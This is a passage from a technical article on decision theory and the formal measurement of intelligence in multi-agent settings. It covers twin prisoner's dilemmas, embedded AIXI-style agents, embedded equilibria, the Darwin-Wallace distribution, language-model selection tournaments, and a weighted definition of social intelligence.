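| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 71% | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 3 | 1 |

### Is the correlation a reason to cooperate?

Evidential decision theory recommends the action that a player would be happiest to learn they had taken. Learning that they had cooperated would be good news about the other player, so the theory counts this as a reason to cooperate. Causal decision theory considers only what an action causes. Since neither player's choice affects the other's, causal decision theory recommends defecting at every value of p.

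In the best argument for defecting, a friend has already seen the copy's choice and wants the player to earn as much as possible. The friend hopes the player will defect in either case, because defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperated, and 1 instead of 0 if it defected. The player therefore knows what the friend would advise without knowing what the copy chose. On this argument, cooperating would be good news about the copy's choice but would do nothing to change it.

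Evidential decision theorists can answer that the friend is comparing outcomes that never happen. A deterministic program can't defect while its exact copy, with the same information, cooperates, so payoffs of 5 and 0 are impossible. Of the two remaining outcomes, mutual cooperation is better for both. Pairs of copies that reason evidentially receive three times as much as pairs that reason causally.

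A causal decision theorist can accept this and still think that cooperating is a mistake. Someone who picks a program before the copying causes both copies' choices, so causal decision theory also recommends picking a program that cooperates. Once there are two copies, neither can influence the other. The theories agree about which program to install but disagree about what a player should do afterwards. This is awkward for causal decision theory, because a causal reasoner would pay to commit itself in advance to a choice it will later regard as irrational.

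*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* favors evidential decision theory for agents that are part of the world they model. Causal decision theory treats a choice as an intervention from outside that world. The paper argues that the agent's deliberation is a process inside the world, and that an agent who treats its choice as external discards information about similar agents. This is a good argument about prediction but a less decisive one about choice, because a causal decision theorist can use the same information to predict the copy and then defect anyway.

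### Agents that predict their own actions

The paper builds evidential reasoning into agents like AIXI. An ordinary Bayesian agent updates its beliefs about its environment only on its observations and rewards. An embedded agent treats itself as part of the world it predicts. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe and predicts the agent's own actions as well as everything else. Before acting, the agent works out what it would believe about its universe if it took each action, and what reward it would then expect. After acting, it updates on both the action and the result.

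Suppose an embedded agent is about to play one round of the prisoner's dilemma and considers four universes possible, with these probabilities:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Agent defects | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If the agent cooperates, it must be in one of the two universes in the top row, so the other player cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80%. That is above 5/7, so the agent cooperates. One player's move doesn't affect the other's in any universe in the table. The correlation comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty about which universe it is in. An agent with separate beliefs about itself and the other player would think the other player had a 50% chance of cooperating whatever its own move was, so it would defect.

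The paper calls this connection functional similarity and measures it in bits. For a universe that combines policy π with environment ν, the degree of similarity is

S = log₂ [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where w is the agent's initial probability for the policy, the environment or the two together. In the table, a universe where the choices match has S = log₂(0.4/0.25), or about 0.68 bits, and one where they differ has about −1.32. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.28 bits. This average is the mutual information between policy and environment, meaning how much the agent would learn about one from the other. If S is zero for every universe, an embedded agent with optimal planning behaves exactly like an ordinary one.

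Real agents can be similar because they share an origin, such as common genes or the same underlying AI model, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. But S describes the agent's beliefs, which can be wrong, so an agent could be certain that it resembles a complete stranger.

### Does simplicity favour copies?

Beliefs that favor universes with short programs always imply some similarity between an agent's policy and its environment. The paper proves this for every reference machine, and also proves that S has no upper limit. The proof constructs a policy and an environment that share a long subroutine. Separate descriptions of the two must each include the subroutine, but a description of a universe containing both needs to include it only once.

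The paper also uses description length to argue that an agent should start with a high probability of facing a copy. This doesn't follow so easily, because there are many more ways for the second agent to be different. A universe with two copies has far more weight than any particular universe with two different agents, but if each agent takes 500 bits to describe, the second could be any of about 2^500 programs, and their combined weight can make up for the tiny weight of each. Whether a copy is more likely than a different agent may then depend on details of the reference machine, such as whether the code for "repeat the last agent" is shorter than the code for "a new agent follows".

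Another result in favour of linked beliefs doesn't depend on program length. On average, an embedded agent's predictions are at least as good as those of an agent that keeps the same beliefs about itself and its environment separate. However, the average uses the embedded agent's own initial probabilities, so the result gives no guarantee if those are badly wrong. Linked beliefs can slow learning in universes where agents are less alike than the embedded agent assumed.

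### Copies that have to discover each other

Two identical agents may not know that they are identical. In the paper's main example, two such agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 instead of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and care only about the current round. Each agent initially assigns probability α to the other being a copy. It assigns the remaining probability to the other's policy being an independent draw from the same range of policies as its own.

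With these payoffs, cooperating earns 1 more than defecting if the other player is a copy and 1 less if it isn't. So an agent cooperates once it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy. If α, the initial probability of facing a copy, is below one half, both agents begin by defecting, but each time their choices match, both become more confident that they are facing a copy.

Suppose α is 20% and each agent expects a tenth of independent opponents to defect forever. Of the rest, it expects half of those still defecting to start cooperating in each new round. After one round of mutual defection, each agent assigns a 31% probability to facing a copy. This rises to 43% after two rounds and 54% after three, so both agents cooperate from the fourth round on. If α is 5%, the probability never rises above 34%, because an opponent who always defects would also explain the mutual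 defection, and the agents defect forever. A program playing its copy can therefore end up earning either 2 or 1 per round, depending on its initial value of α.

An ordinary agent can also learn to cooperate in this game if it doesn't know the rules and considers an environment where the other player always copies the agent's current move. It would then cooperate because it thinks its choice causes the other player's. The paper points out that this belief is false and says that giving it a high initial probability would be hard to justify. But "the other player does what I do" is a very short rule, so a simplicity weighting would give it a relatively high probability. AIXI might therefore cooperate with its copy without using evidential decision theory.

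### Equilibria between similar agents

The definition of a Nash equilibrium assumes that the other players keep their strategies when one player switches, but copies of that player would switch too. The paper therefore defines two alternatives.

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each player follows the policy that is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to the other players' choices, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an *embedded equilibrium*, the players also share a rule for what one player's change of choice would imply about everyone else. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but not every subjective one is an embedded equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium in which the rule is that everyone else stays the same.

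Mutual cooperation in the twin prisoner's dilemma is an embedded equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium. Showing this requires defining what a player who never defects should expect from defecting. The paper starts with beliefs in which both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε, then lets ε shrink towards zero. However small ε gets, a player who defects should be certain that the other does too. So defecting earns 1, cooperating earns 3, and the players cooperate. If ε were instead the probability that one player defects and the other cooperates, a player would expect to earn 5 by defecting.

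This differs from correlated equilibrium, in which players coordinate through a common signal. Drivers coordinate through a traffic light, but a driver who runs a red light doesn't expect drivers on the other road to run one too. In an embedded equilibrium, a player who considers breaking the pattern expects similar players to break it too.

The equilibrium's weak point is that it depends on beliefs about choices that nobody makes. Agents can't correct these beliefs by observation, and in games with unknown rewards the beliefs are almost unconstrained. The paper proves that any combination of deterministic policies, however foolish, is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. The same is true of subjective Nash equilibria for ordinary agents. Embedded agents may be even more likely to get stuck with bad policies, because they can take their own deviation as evidence that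 they live in a bad universe.

### How an embedded agent can believe in its equals

Like AIXI, an embedded agent that considers all computable universes is not itself computable, so none of those universes contains it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers two solutions. One adapts reflective oracles to hypotheses about whole universes. The other is a new predictor, the reflective universal inductor, which averages over all universes of a certain kind, including universes whose inhabitants use the predictor. The paper proves that this predictor exists.

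A reflective oracle lets agents start with different beliefs and plan infinitely far ahead, but it assigns the probability of programs that never finish to arbitrary outputs. The new predictor leaves that probability out, but its users must all start with the same beliefs and can plan only a limited number of steps ahead at any time. Both solutions require all agents to share one oracle.

With either solution, the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth about each other. For repeated games with known payoffs, the paper proves that optimal planners with such beliefs come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all use the same model of the universe, their play also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. For games with unknown rules and private observations, the paper proves only a weaker, subjective version.

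These theorems don't show that similar agents will cooperate. The agents in the example with α cooperated because of the initial probabilities. The paper leaves open how embedded agents could explore safely enough to escape bad beliefs, and whether the results survive when real systems only approximate ideal prediction. It suggests that large numbers of AI agents built on the same model might use their similarity to coordinate with little communication, but it reports no experiments on this.

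### Other ways to put the agent in the world

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study the case without an oracle in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their agent, Joint AIXI, uses one simplicity-weighted mixture of programs to predict a single sequence of alternating actions and observations. This makes it an evidential reasoner, because programs that predicted its past actions well also get more weight in its predictions about the world.

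Joint AIXI can fail to learn a very simple environment, which gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent chooses action 1 and 0 whenever it chooses action 0. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequence of actions, the probability that Joint AIXI's model assigns to the correct sequence of rewards falls towards zero. Under AIXI's model, that probability stays above a fixed positive number. This happens because the actions in the sequence are uncomputable, so no program in Joint AIXI's mixture can explain them, and trying to fit them spoils the model's predictions of the rewards.

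The result describes a worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. Nobody has shown whether Joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence itself. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial fix, which is to rescale the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol so that they add up to 1. They otherwise add up to less than 1 because some programs stop. With this change, the model learns every deterministic environment that keeps running. Whether it also works for random environments is an open problem.

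Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own future actions. It considers every action for the current step and assumes that afterwards it will behave as its model of itself predicts. As the model learns to predict these one-step improvements, the agent in effect looks two steps ahead, then three, and so on. Under certain conditions, it eventually does as well as AIXI. But because it keeps its predictions about itself separate from its beliefs about the environment, its own cooperation gives it no evidence that a copy will cooperate.

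*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* uses reflective oracles to show that Self-AIXI's model of itself can include the policy it actually follows, which Catt and colleagues had not shown. Catt and colleagues had also conjectured that one of their theory's conditions would hold for all reasonable sets of hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* disproves this with a simplicity-weighted agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead. For a suitable reference machine and environment, the agent never learns to act optimally, even though its beliefs contain a grain of truth.

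Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went furthest in 2012, defining intelligence for agents embedded in space and time. In their most extreme version, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. The universe can alter or erase those bits like any others. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embedded agents, but they doubt a theory with so few assumptions is useful.

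### Reading the other player's code

Players who can read each other's code don't need to guess how similar they are. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that receives the other's program as input. One such program cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, they both cooperate. If one player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium when players choose programs.

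Causal decision theorists can accept this equilibrium, because changing one's program causes the other program to act differently. But the equilibrium is fragile, since two programs that behave identically will defect against each other if one has an extra blank line. Barasz and colleagues dealt with this in 2014 by using programs that look for a mathematical proof that the other will cooperate, and cooperate if they find one. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that two such programs will cooperate even if their code differs.

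In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, agents can infer that another player is similar from how it behaves, instead of reading its code. This is closer to how people interact, since they can't read each other's minds. It also revives the dispute between the decision theories, because a player who only infers that the other is similar has no influence on what the other does.

### What a score against similar opponents would measure

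A fixed opponent cannot test how an agent deals with opponents that resemble it. Suppose the opponent in a single-round prisoner's dilemma cooperates with probability c, whoever it is playing. An agent that always defects earns 1 + 4c on average, and one that always cooperates earns 3c. The defector earns at least 1 more for every value of c, so it scores higher over any collection of such opponents, however Υ weights them. If each agent plays its own copy, the cooperator earns 3 and the defector earns 1.

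The right result depends on what the examiner changes when a new agent takes the test. If the examiner replaces only the agent and keeps the same opponent, the test follows causal decision theory, and defectors score higher. If the opponent is also replaced, with a copy of the new agent, the test follows evidential decision theory for exact copies, and cooperators score higher. The same choice arises in Orseau and Ring's definition if the tape contains another copy of the agent. Extended environments that run a copy of the agent also replace both, so a causal decision theorist could object that they reward agents for having cooperative copies rather than for choosing well.

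A high score against copies doesn't require much intelligence either. A program that always cooperates gets 3 against its copy, the most that two identical players can average in this game. Similarity can even lower the score. If two players win only by going through different doors, deterministic copies with the same information always fail because they choose the same door. Two much simpler programs, one that always goes left and one that always goes right, always succeed.

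A better test would mix opponents and give the agent enough information to work out which kind it is facing. Suppose half the rounds are against a copy and half are against a program that always defects. Always cooperating earns 1.5 per round and always defecting earns 1. An agent that cooperates only with its copy earns 2, so the test rewards recognising a similar opponent. But a causal reasoner that recognises its copy every time will still defect and earn 1, the same as a program that always defects because it can't tell the opponents apart.

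## Filling the test with agents of similar ability

A test against copies gives weak agents weak opponents, and a test against fixed opponents needs someone to supply capable ones. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argued that Υ gives almost no weight to environments with other minds, and they proposed another option. They start with a random population of agents, let them interact, and make the successful ones more common. The result is the Darwin-Wallace distribution, a weighting of multi-agent environments named after the two discoverers of natural selection. It could replace the simplicity weights in Υ.

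### How the weights change

A multi-agent environment consists of a base environment μ and m agents that fill its places. At each step, the base environment takes an action from every agent and gives each one an observation and a reward between −1 and 1. The starting weight is the environment's simplicity weight times those of the agents:

2^(−K(μ)) × 2^(−K(π₁)) × … × 2^(−K(π_m))

A 10-bit environment with two 20-bit agents starts with a weight of 2^(−50). At this stage, agents with long programs are at least as rare as under Υ. Even a second copy of the same agent adds another 20 bits, because the formula treats the agents as independent.

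After each step, every agent might lose its place. The probability depends on R, its average reward so far:

d(R) = δ(1 − R)/2 + ε

Here δ sets how much rewards affect the chance of removal, and ε is a small risk of removal that even a perfect agent faces. Suppose δ is 0.5 and ε is 0.01. An agent with an average reward of 0.6 has a 0.5 × 0.4/2 + 0.01 = 0.11 chance of removal, and one with an average reward of −0.6 has a 0.5 × 1.6/2 + 0.01 = 0.41 chance. Out of 100 agents of each type, about 89 of the better ones and 59 of the worse ones survive the step.

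New agents then fill the empty places. At each step, a new base environment may also replace the old one, with fixed probability c, while the agents stay. If c is 0.01, this happens about once every 100 steps. The Darwin-Wallace distribution of degree i multiplies the base environment's simplicity weight by the probability of each agent after i steps. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare this to life on Earth, where a mammal is far more likely today than in the Precambrian.

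The effect of selection depends on where the new agents come from, and the 2011 paper allows two sources. If they come from the starting distribution, selection has little effect. In the example, the better agents keep their places for about 9 steps on average and the worse ones for 2.4. If the two types are equally simple, the better type levels off at 79% of their combined number. That advantage of 3.7 to 1 offsets less than two extra bits of program. Even a perfect agent's advantage over the worst possible one is only 51 to 1, which offsets less than six bits, so a capable agent whose program is 100 bits longer than its rivals' would stay extremely rare at every degree.

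If new agents come from the current distribution instead, the advantage compounds. Suppose nearly all agents average −0.6. A rare type that averages 0.6 then becomes about 30% more common with each step, and makes up for 100 extra bits in about 264 steps. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes a version that takes replacements from the previous generation's distribution, and only a version with this compounding effect can make capable agents common.

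### Identical bodies and changing environments

Success in nature is a poor guide to intelligence. Cockroaches and bacteria vastly outnumber people, though an individual bacterium can't adapt to much. The Darwin-Wallace distribution therefore gives all agents the same possible actions and observations, and the base environment has to treat them equally. A hard shell or fast breeding can't help an agent survive, so differences in survival have to come from behaviour or luck. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues call the result a "distribution of mind forms".

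The base environment changes so that agents can't survive by specializing in just one. A program with a perfect route through one maze does well until that maze disappears, while an agent that can learn new mazes keeps doing well. Most base environments will be very simple, so the other agents are supposed to provide most of the difficulty.

Selection only changes how common each program is. Agents don't reproduce, mutate or inherit anything, so despite the name, this is not a simulation of evolution.

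### Testing level by level

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues don't suggest running this process in full. Their practical version replaces natural selection with an examiner:

1. Put a first group of agents of unknown ability into multi-agent environments.
2. Run them for long enough to get a reliable average reward for each.
3. Keep the best with high probability, remove most of the worst, and add some new agents.
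4. Use the agents that passed to build the next level of the test.

The examiner can use existing AI algorithms rather than wait a long time for a capable agent to appear among random programs. The examiner can also choose how much the agents compete. Agents compete for a reward that disappears when one of them collects it, but have reason to cooperate if it remains for the others.

*Turing Tests with Turing Machines* applies the same idea to the Turing test, in which a human judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The person is the reference that the machine has to imitate, which makes the test unsuitable for machines far below or above human level. In a recursive Turing test, machines that did well at one level become the references at the next.

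The simplest version uses matching pennies and needs no judge. Each agent plays a sample of reference players from the current distribution, and its average result is its score at that level. Its new probability is proportional to r × old probability + (1 − r) × score, where r sets how slowly the distribution changes. Suppose r is 0.5 and there are only two agents. A starts with a probability of 80% and scores 0.3, while B starts with 20% and scores 0.7. After one round, the probabilities are 55% and 45%, and after two they are 42.5% and 57.5%.

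If the scores stayed the same, the probabilities would level off at 30% and 70%. An agent that scores twice as much as another ends up only twice as common, however many levels there are, so this rule is much weaker than one in which advantages compound. Matching pennies is also a poor filter because a coin tosser wins half its rounds at every level.

A more elaborate version has three machines. An interrogator sends a string of symbols, a reference player tries to match it, and the agent being tested tries to imitate the reference player. The interrogator earns points when the reference player succeeds and when the imitator fails. Rewarding only the first would lead the interrogator to ask trivial questions, while rewarding only the second would let it send random strings, which would make the reference player guess and leave nothing to imitate. The paper suggests having general learning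 agents take turns in all three roles, so that the interrogators improve along with the players. But it describes even the two-player version as intractable, and recommends a rating system like the one in chess instead.

### What happened when agents shared a board

Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo ran experiments in 2012 to see what other agents do to a test. They used the anYnt boards with nine cells, where Good and Evil leave positive and negative rewards as they move. This time, Good and Evil avoided cells with other agents in them. Six agents took part:

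- Three were learning algorithms: Q-learning and two relatives of it, SARSA and QV-learning.
- The oracle knew where Good would go next.
- The follower moved to Good's cell if Good was next to it, and otherwise moved at random while avoiding Evil.
- The random agent chose every move at random.

Each agent first played alone on 100 boards, for 10,000 steps per board. The random agent averaged 0 and the follower slightly over 0.5. The three learners improved slowly and got close to the follower's score by the end.

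In the competitive setting, agents in the same cell split the reward. In the cooperative setting, every agent received the average of everyone's rewards.

| Agents on the board | Steps | Learners when competing | Learners when cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 10,000 | About as bad as random play | Equally lost |
| Three learners and the random agent | 10,000 | Below 0.02 | Worse on average |
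| Three learners | 100,000 | Q-learning and SARSA near 0.2, QV-learning near 0.1 | Slightly better overall, especially SARSA |

The learners did badly even when they were tested only with each other and an agent that moved at random. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues attribute this to the size of the learners' tables. On a nine-cell board, each extra agent multiplies the number of possible arrangements by up to nine, so five extra agents multiply it by up to 59,049. Cooperation was also difficult because the agents shared an average reward, which made it hard for each one to learn whether its own move had helped.

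They also put two Q-learning agents on one team and two SARSA agents on another. The teams did about equally well, but within each team one agent averaged around 0.13 and the other close to 0. Some of that gap comes from the method, which sorted each team's results into better and worse before averaging them, so two identical agents whose scores varied by chance would also show a gap.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues conclude that the Darwin-Wallace distribution may need only one generation to become much more demanding, since even agents of low ability make a test harder. They suggest that social intelligence might be measurable with opponents less able than the agent being tested. They also guess that people would cope with the crowded boards on which the learners' scores fell sharply.

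But the results don't show that the boards became more social, since mindless moving objects would probably have enlarged the tables in the same way.

A later experiment supports this reading. In *Factors of Collective Intelligence*, Chmait, Dowe and colleagues (2016) tested groups of ten cooperating agents on a related task, where agents could share a cell without losing reward. The learners' tables recorded only the agent's own position and the step number, so adding agents didn't make the tables bigger. On the smallest boards, Q-learning scored 0.25 alone and 0.40 in a group that shared one table, and SARSA went from 0.27 to 0.45. On the largest boards, the scores were about 0.02 alone and 0.03 in a group. Adding agents raised scores here but lowered them in the 2012 experiment, and how the learners stored and shared information explains much of the difference. Neither experiment tested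 whether an agent could understand a peer.

### Selection among language models

Nobody appears to have run the full level-by-level programme with recent AI systems, but several researchers have put language models through similar selection, mostly to study cooperation. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) had models write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and examined which mixes would survive if high scorers spread. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applied the same method to four newer models.

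The closest match is a set of seven tournaments in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025). Most began with two copies each of ten classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and of two language models, for a total of 24 players. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, everyone played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against everyone else, and the results determined how many copies of each player entered the next phase. If a player scored 20% above average per move, its number of copies grew by 44% before rounding. One tournament added a random player in every phase, much as the Darwin-Wallace distribution brings in new agents.

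The language models nearly always survived, but how well they did depended on the conditions. OpenAI's models cooperated readily, which Payne and Alloui-Cros describe as catastrophic in hostile populations. In one tournament, Google's Gemini drove out OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals. The models were small and dated from 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. The tournaments also used only the prisoner's dilemma, so a player could succeed without being good at any other game.

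### Does it take intelligence to measure intelligence?

If a test's difficulty depends on the other agents in it, we seem to need their scores before we can interpret anyone else's. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues answer this circularity objection with recursion. Agents at the lowest level are chosen using simplicity weights, which don't require any scores, and the results at each level determine the agents at the next.

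This removes the logical circle, but the scores still depend on the population. Two laboratories that start with different algorithms could each certify an agent at level 5, and the only way to compare the two agents might be to have them play each other. The Darwin-Wallace distribution therefore lacks the independence from other agents that Legg and Hutter valued in Υ. In *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014) also concede that the recursion is hard to turn into a definition of social intelligence or a procedure for building tests, and their own definition leaves the choice of agents open.

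A test also needs a way to judge the results. In matching pennies, a payoff table is enough. For other tasks, Hernández-Orallo (2020), in *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test*, separates the effort of setting a problem, solving it and checking the answer. Anyone can check whether a robot has left a maze, but judging the translation of a poem takes skill. An examiner can therefore be less capable than the agent when answers are easy to check. For answers that are harder to check, Hernández-Orallo proposes machine judges that learn during the test and look for questions that are neither too easy nor too hard. This extends the machine judges of 2012 but doesn't provide a population of agents of similar ability.

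A test reveals little about an agent whose opponents or teammates are far too good or too bad, as Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2015) point out in *Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds*. A single degree i for everyone would therefore give most agents opponents and teammates at the wrong level. An examiner would have to find the level that suits each agent and report it along with the score.

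### Luck and local conventions

Selection depends on chance, so good agents often disappear. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, an agent that averages 0.6 has about a 10% chance of keeping its place for 20 steps. The mathematical definition averages over all possible runs, which evens out luck, but an actual test might be run only once. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of their main conditions once.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) repeated their simulation ten times. Each run had 20 agents that all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their standing instructions. The agents solved arithmetic problems, and when one went bankrupt, an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions replaced its own. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. When only output length cost money, accuracy fell to 10%. In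 eight of the ten runs that charged for length, every agent at the end descended from a single founder.

So a population can lose most of its variety within 25 rounds, which would leave a test with little range of opponents. The outcome depended on more than luck, though, because every run that penalised length ended with lower accuracy than every run that penalised mistakes. Starting conditions don't always matter much. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) modelled selection among three types of language-model agent that wrote programs to play for them, and in one game the same type took over from most starting mixes.

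Starting conditions matter more when agents need to coordinate. Suppose agents meet in pairs and each earns 1 if both keep to the same side and −1 if they don't. If 60% always keep left and the rest always keep right, a left-keeper averages 0.2 and a right-keeper −0.2, so their chances of removal are 0.21 and 0.31. Keeping left therefore spreads until everyone does it. If 60% had kept right, that rule would have spread instead, though neither rule is more intelligent. Once everyone keeps left, an agent that has to learn the convention earns slightly less than one that always keeps left.

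Replacing the base environment is the main safeguard against this type of specialisation, but a convention can survive the change if the new environment also rewards keeping to the same side. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo recommend a varied set of agents for a similar reason. If the set is too small, an agent can specialise in those few, as some predators specialise in one kind of prey.

The distribution's formula may help here, apparently by accident, because it draws each agent independently, even if the agents became successful together. If half of all possible runs end with everyone keeping left and half with everyone keeping right, four agents drawn this way have only a one in eight chance of all keeping to the same side. An agent that can work out which convention each of the others follows would then have an advantage, although the selection process didn't favour that ability.

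### Capable agents that fail early

A capable agent can also fail a level because the level is too low for it. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a very simple program can beat the smartest human at many simple tasks. An agent that looks for a strategy behind its opponents' random moves could do worse than one that ignores those moves. They answer that failing one level doesn't predict how an agent will do at higher ones, so it might return at a higher level and do well.

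How often an agent returns to the test depends on how new agents are chosen. If replacements are drawn according to simplicity weights, which favor shorter programs, an agent with a 500-bit program would almost never return. In the level-by-level version, the examiner can enter the agent again, but would first have to suspect that the original result was wrong.

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues accept that the full distribution is uncomputable, partly because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity. Using a measure of complexity that also counts running time would make it computable, but computing it would still be far too slow for practical use. They also admit that it leaves open choices such as the number of agents, the degree and the chance of removal. They defend the distribution as a way of thinking about which environments call for intelligence, and suggest testing level by level in practice.

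They say that this testing could continue far beyond human intelligence. But selection without mutation can't produce new agents, so a practical test can only be as demanding as the agents that its examiners find or build. The full distribution avoids this limit because it gives every possible agent some probability from the start.

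## Defining social intelligence by a choice of games, opponents and teammates

An examiner can choose the other agents directly instead of relying on selection. In 2014 Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo defined social intelligence as an agent's average reward over a set of games that it plays with other agents from a given pool. The definition does not specify the games, the pool or the weight of each, so it is a template for many measures.

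They started from the psychologist Edward Thorndike's 1920 description of social intelligence as understanding and managing people, and acting wisely towards them. They extended this definition to animals and machines, and made it depend only on performance. An agent that is generous and outgoing but earns little reward has low social intelligence in this sense.

### The formula

Υ_soc(π) = Σ_μ w_M(μ) · Σ_i w_S(i, μ) · Σ_l w_L(l) · R_i(μ, l, π)

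- *μ* is a game with a fixed number of places for agents, and w_M(μ) is its weight.
- *i* is the place that agent π takes, such as White or Black in chess, and w_S(i, μ) is the weight of that place.
- *l* is the rest of the line-up, which fills the other places with agents from the pool, and w_L(l) is its weight.
- *R_i(μ, l, π)* is the average reward per step that π can expect in that place with those other agents.

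If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and each set of weights adds up to 1, the score also lies between −1 and 1.

With a pool of three players, a full test on tic-tac-toe takes six pairings, since the agent plays each opponent from both places. Five-a-side football has nine other places, and the same player from the pool can fill several of them, so there are 3⁹ = 19,683 line-ups for each place the agent could take. A practical test therefore has to use a sample of line-ups.

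Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo suggest a simplification: each agent in the pool has its own weight, and a line-up's weight is the product of its members' weights. If strong players have a tenth of the weight, a football line-up with nine of them has only a billionth. Every game also draws its players from the same pool, so a chess program might have to play football. They accept this because they want the other agents to cope with different games.

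### Teams

Two places belong to the same team if they always receive the same reward. Teams are part of the rules, so agents can't leave them, but agents can form and break alliances during play. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo added teams because they thought less capable agents would rarely cooperate without them.

They distinguish two kinds of social intelligence. The competitive kind is the ability to do well when others compete for the same rewards, and the cooperative kind is the ability to do well when others share them. An examiner can measure each by choosing suitable games, but the two overlap. In a three-player contest, for example, two players may do best by cooperating against the third.

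In team games, a strong pool of players gives an agent both tougher opponents and better teammates. These have opposite effects on its score, so an average over both can hide how well the agent copes with either.

### What the definition changes

Like Υ, this score is a weighted average of expected rewards, and it doesn't matter how the agent earns them. If every game has only one place, there are no line-ups to average over, and the formula is almost the same as Υ. The main remaining difference is that this score uses the average reward per step, while Υ uses the total.

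When a game has more than one place for an agent, the definition separates the other agents from the rest of the environment. The examiner can then give a capable opponent half the weight, however long its code is. This removes Υ's problem of negligible weights, but only because the examiner chooses the weights.

The choice of opponents can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents each play matching pennies as the matcher, who gains 1 when the two moves match and loses 1 when they differ. Agent A always plays heads, and agent B copies its opponent's last move. One opponent alternates between heads and tails, and another plays ten heads, then ten tails, and so on. In the long run, A averages 0 against both opponents, while B averages −1 against the first and 0.8 against the second.

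| Opponent | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| Alternates every round | 0 | −1 |
| Plays runs of ten | 0 | 0.8 |

A wins half its rounds against each opponent, so it scores 0. B loses whenever its opponent switches, which happens every round against the alternating opponent and one round in ten against the other. If the alternating opponent has weight w, B scores −w + 0.8(1 − w) = 0.8 − 1.8w. B therefore ranks above A only if w is below 4/9.

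If the examiner weights the two opponents equally, B scores −0.1, just below A. If the examiner adds a third opponent that plays runs of twenty, against which B averages 0.9, and weights all three equally, B scores 0.23, above A. Weighting the original two by simplicity would probably favour A, because alternating takes less code than counting to ten. If the alternating opponent's program is one bit shorter, that opponent gets two-thirds of the weight and B scores −0.4.

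The weights of the places matter too. If both agents play the mismatcher instead, A still averages 0, but B's results change sign, to 1 and −0.8. If the two places have equal weight, B's results against each opponent cancel out, so A and B tie at 0 whatever the opponents' weights.

Current tests of AI systems make the same kind of choice. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests language-model agents on 24 tasks in mixed-motive games, gives each type of opponent an explicit weight, equal by default. Equal weights are not neutral, because splitting one type into two would double its share relative to each of the others. *Beyond the high score* (2025) describes Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent tests that combine a physical setting with a "background population" of other agents, which is close to a game plus a line-up of opponents and teammates.

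Partners can change results for learned agents as well. *PopGen* (2026) compares five methods of training cooperative agents. In the cooperative cooking game Overcooked, a method called CoMeDi averaged 313 when agents played with their training partners, and the paper's own method, POPPLAY, averaged 212. With unfamiliar partners, CoMeDi averaged 86 and POPPLAY 121. This isn't a controlled comparison, because results varied a lot between runs and each method may have had its own training partners.

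### When a game is social

Putting several agents in a game doesn't make it a social test. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo give the example of two agents that each have to escape from a separate copy of the same maze. Neither agent can see the other or get in its way, so understanding the other agent wouldn't help. This would still be true if the examiner made the task look competitive by adjusting the rewards so that one agent's gain is the other's loss, or cooperative by giving both agents the average reward.

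They therefore propose several measures of how social a test is. *Action dependency* is how much an agent's actions change when the others in the line-up change, and *reward dependency* is how much its average reward changes. The same test can be social for one agent and not for another. With the two opponents above, A has neither dependency, because it always plays heads and always averages 0, while B has both.

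These measures don't fully exclude the mazes. If both agents get the average of their rewards, each one's reward depends on how good the other is at mazes. An agent that learns from rewards might also act differently as a result, even though it knows nothing about the other agent.

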